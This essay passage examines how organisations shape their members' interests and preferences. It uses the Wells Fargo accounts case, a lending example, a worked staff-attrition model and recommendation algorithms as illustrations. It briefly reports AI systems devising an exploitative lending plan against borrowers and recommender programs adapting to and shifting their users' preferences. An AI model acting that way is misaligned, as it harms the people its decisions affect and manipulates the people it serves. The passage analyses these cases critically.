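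In 2016, American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. The regulators estimated that customers might not have authorised about two million accounts, and the bank had dismissed some 5,300 people over such practices. Many of those employees had harmed customers, but the sales targets had also put their own jobs at risk.

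Replacing the loan officers with a program would remove the bonus as a motive, but it might not protect the borrowers. The AI organisations in Shen and colleagues' lending task produced an exploitative plan even though they earned nothing from it. Giving the officers an AI adviser could be worse than using either officers or a program alone. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) found that people who have to choose between honesty and money use AI advice to justify lying for profit. An officer who felt uneasy about a loan could tell himself that the software had recommended it.

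So membership in the system doesn't determine whose interests count. The borrowers aren't part of the bank in any useful sense, but they bear the entire loss. The analyst has to add them to the list and check whether they can make the bank respond, for example through a regulator or a rival lender. The bank's human members also have interests that count, but their presence doesn't ensure that the bank will respect anyone else's.

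### When the system changes what people want

A system can also come to match its members' wishes by changing those wishes. New engineers on the billing team might dislike the ticket count at first but, after three years of rankings, equate a high count with good work. An analyst who surveyed them then would find that the team now does what its members want. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the engineers could still have lost some control, because control includes choosing one's goals as well as reaching them.

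The same can happen when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company has 100 employees and 60 of them object to its hidden fees. Each year, 30% of the objectors leave because of the fees, and 5% of the other employees leave too. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and 60% of the recruits also object to the fees.

1. In the first year, 18 objectors and 2 others leave.
2. The 20 recruits include 12 objectors, so the company now has 54.
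3. After ten years it has about 28, and the number settles towards 20.

Support for the fees has doubled from 40% to 80%, although no individual has changed their opinion. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of people who choose AI agents to deal with each other on their behalf. The mix of preferences in the population changes, and with it the demand for each kind of agent, but using the agents doesn't make the people more or less moral.

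*Memetic Capture* makes a much larger claim, that social media recommendation algorithms have already shown that AI can radicalise politics and sway elections. It cites a 2014 work, which is weak evidence for what happened to whole societies in the following years. The mechanism is plausible at a small scale, and Kenton and colleagues' analysis of recommendation programs explained how a program can adapt to its own influence on its users. The effect on a whole society is much harder to measure because so much else changes at the same time.

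A system can change its members' preferences without corrupting them. An engineer who learns on the job to care about tests would probably be glad of the change. One sensible check is whether people would still endorse a change after learning how it came about. The engineer would, but a customer who has stopped noticing the £2 fee because the company deliberately moved it to the second page of the bill might not.

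A system can change what its customers and staff want. Because their wishes are the standard for judging its prices and working conditions, a team that has got worse can then look as though it has improved. Makers can also change a model's preferences by retraining it, but they can usually record when they did so, and nobody uses the billing program's preferences to judge whether the bills are fair. The analyst can guard against being misled by settling what counts as success before the system has had time to influence the answer. For prices, she can use what customers agreed to when they signed up. For working conditions, she can ask recent recruits and people who have left, as well as those who stayed.
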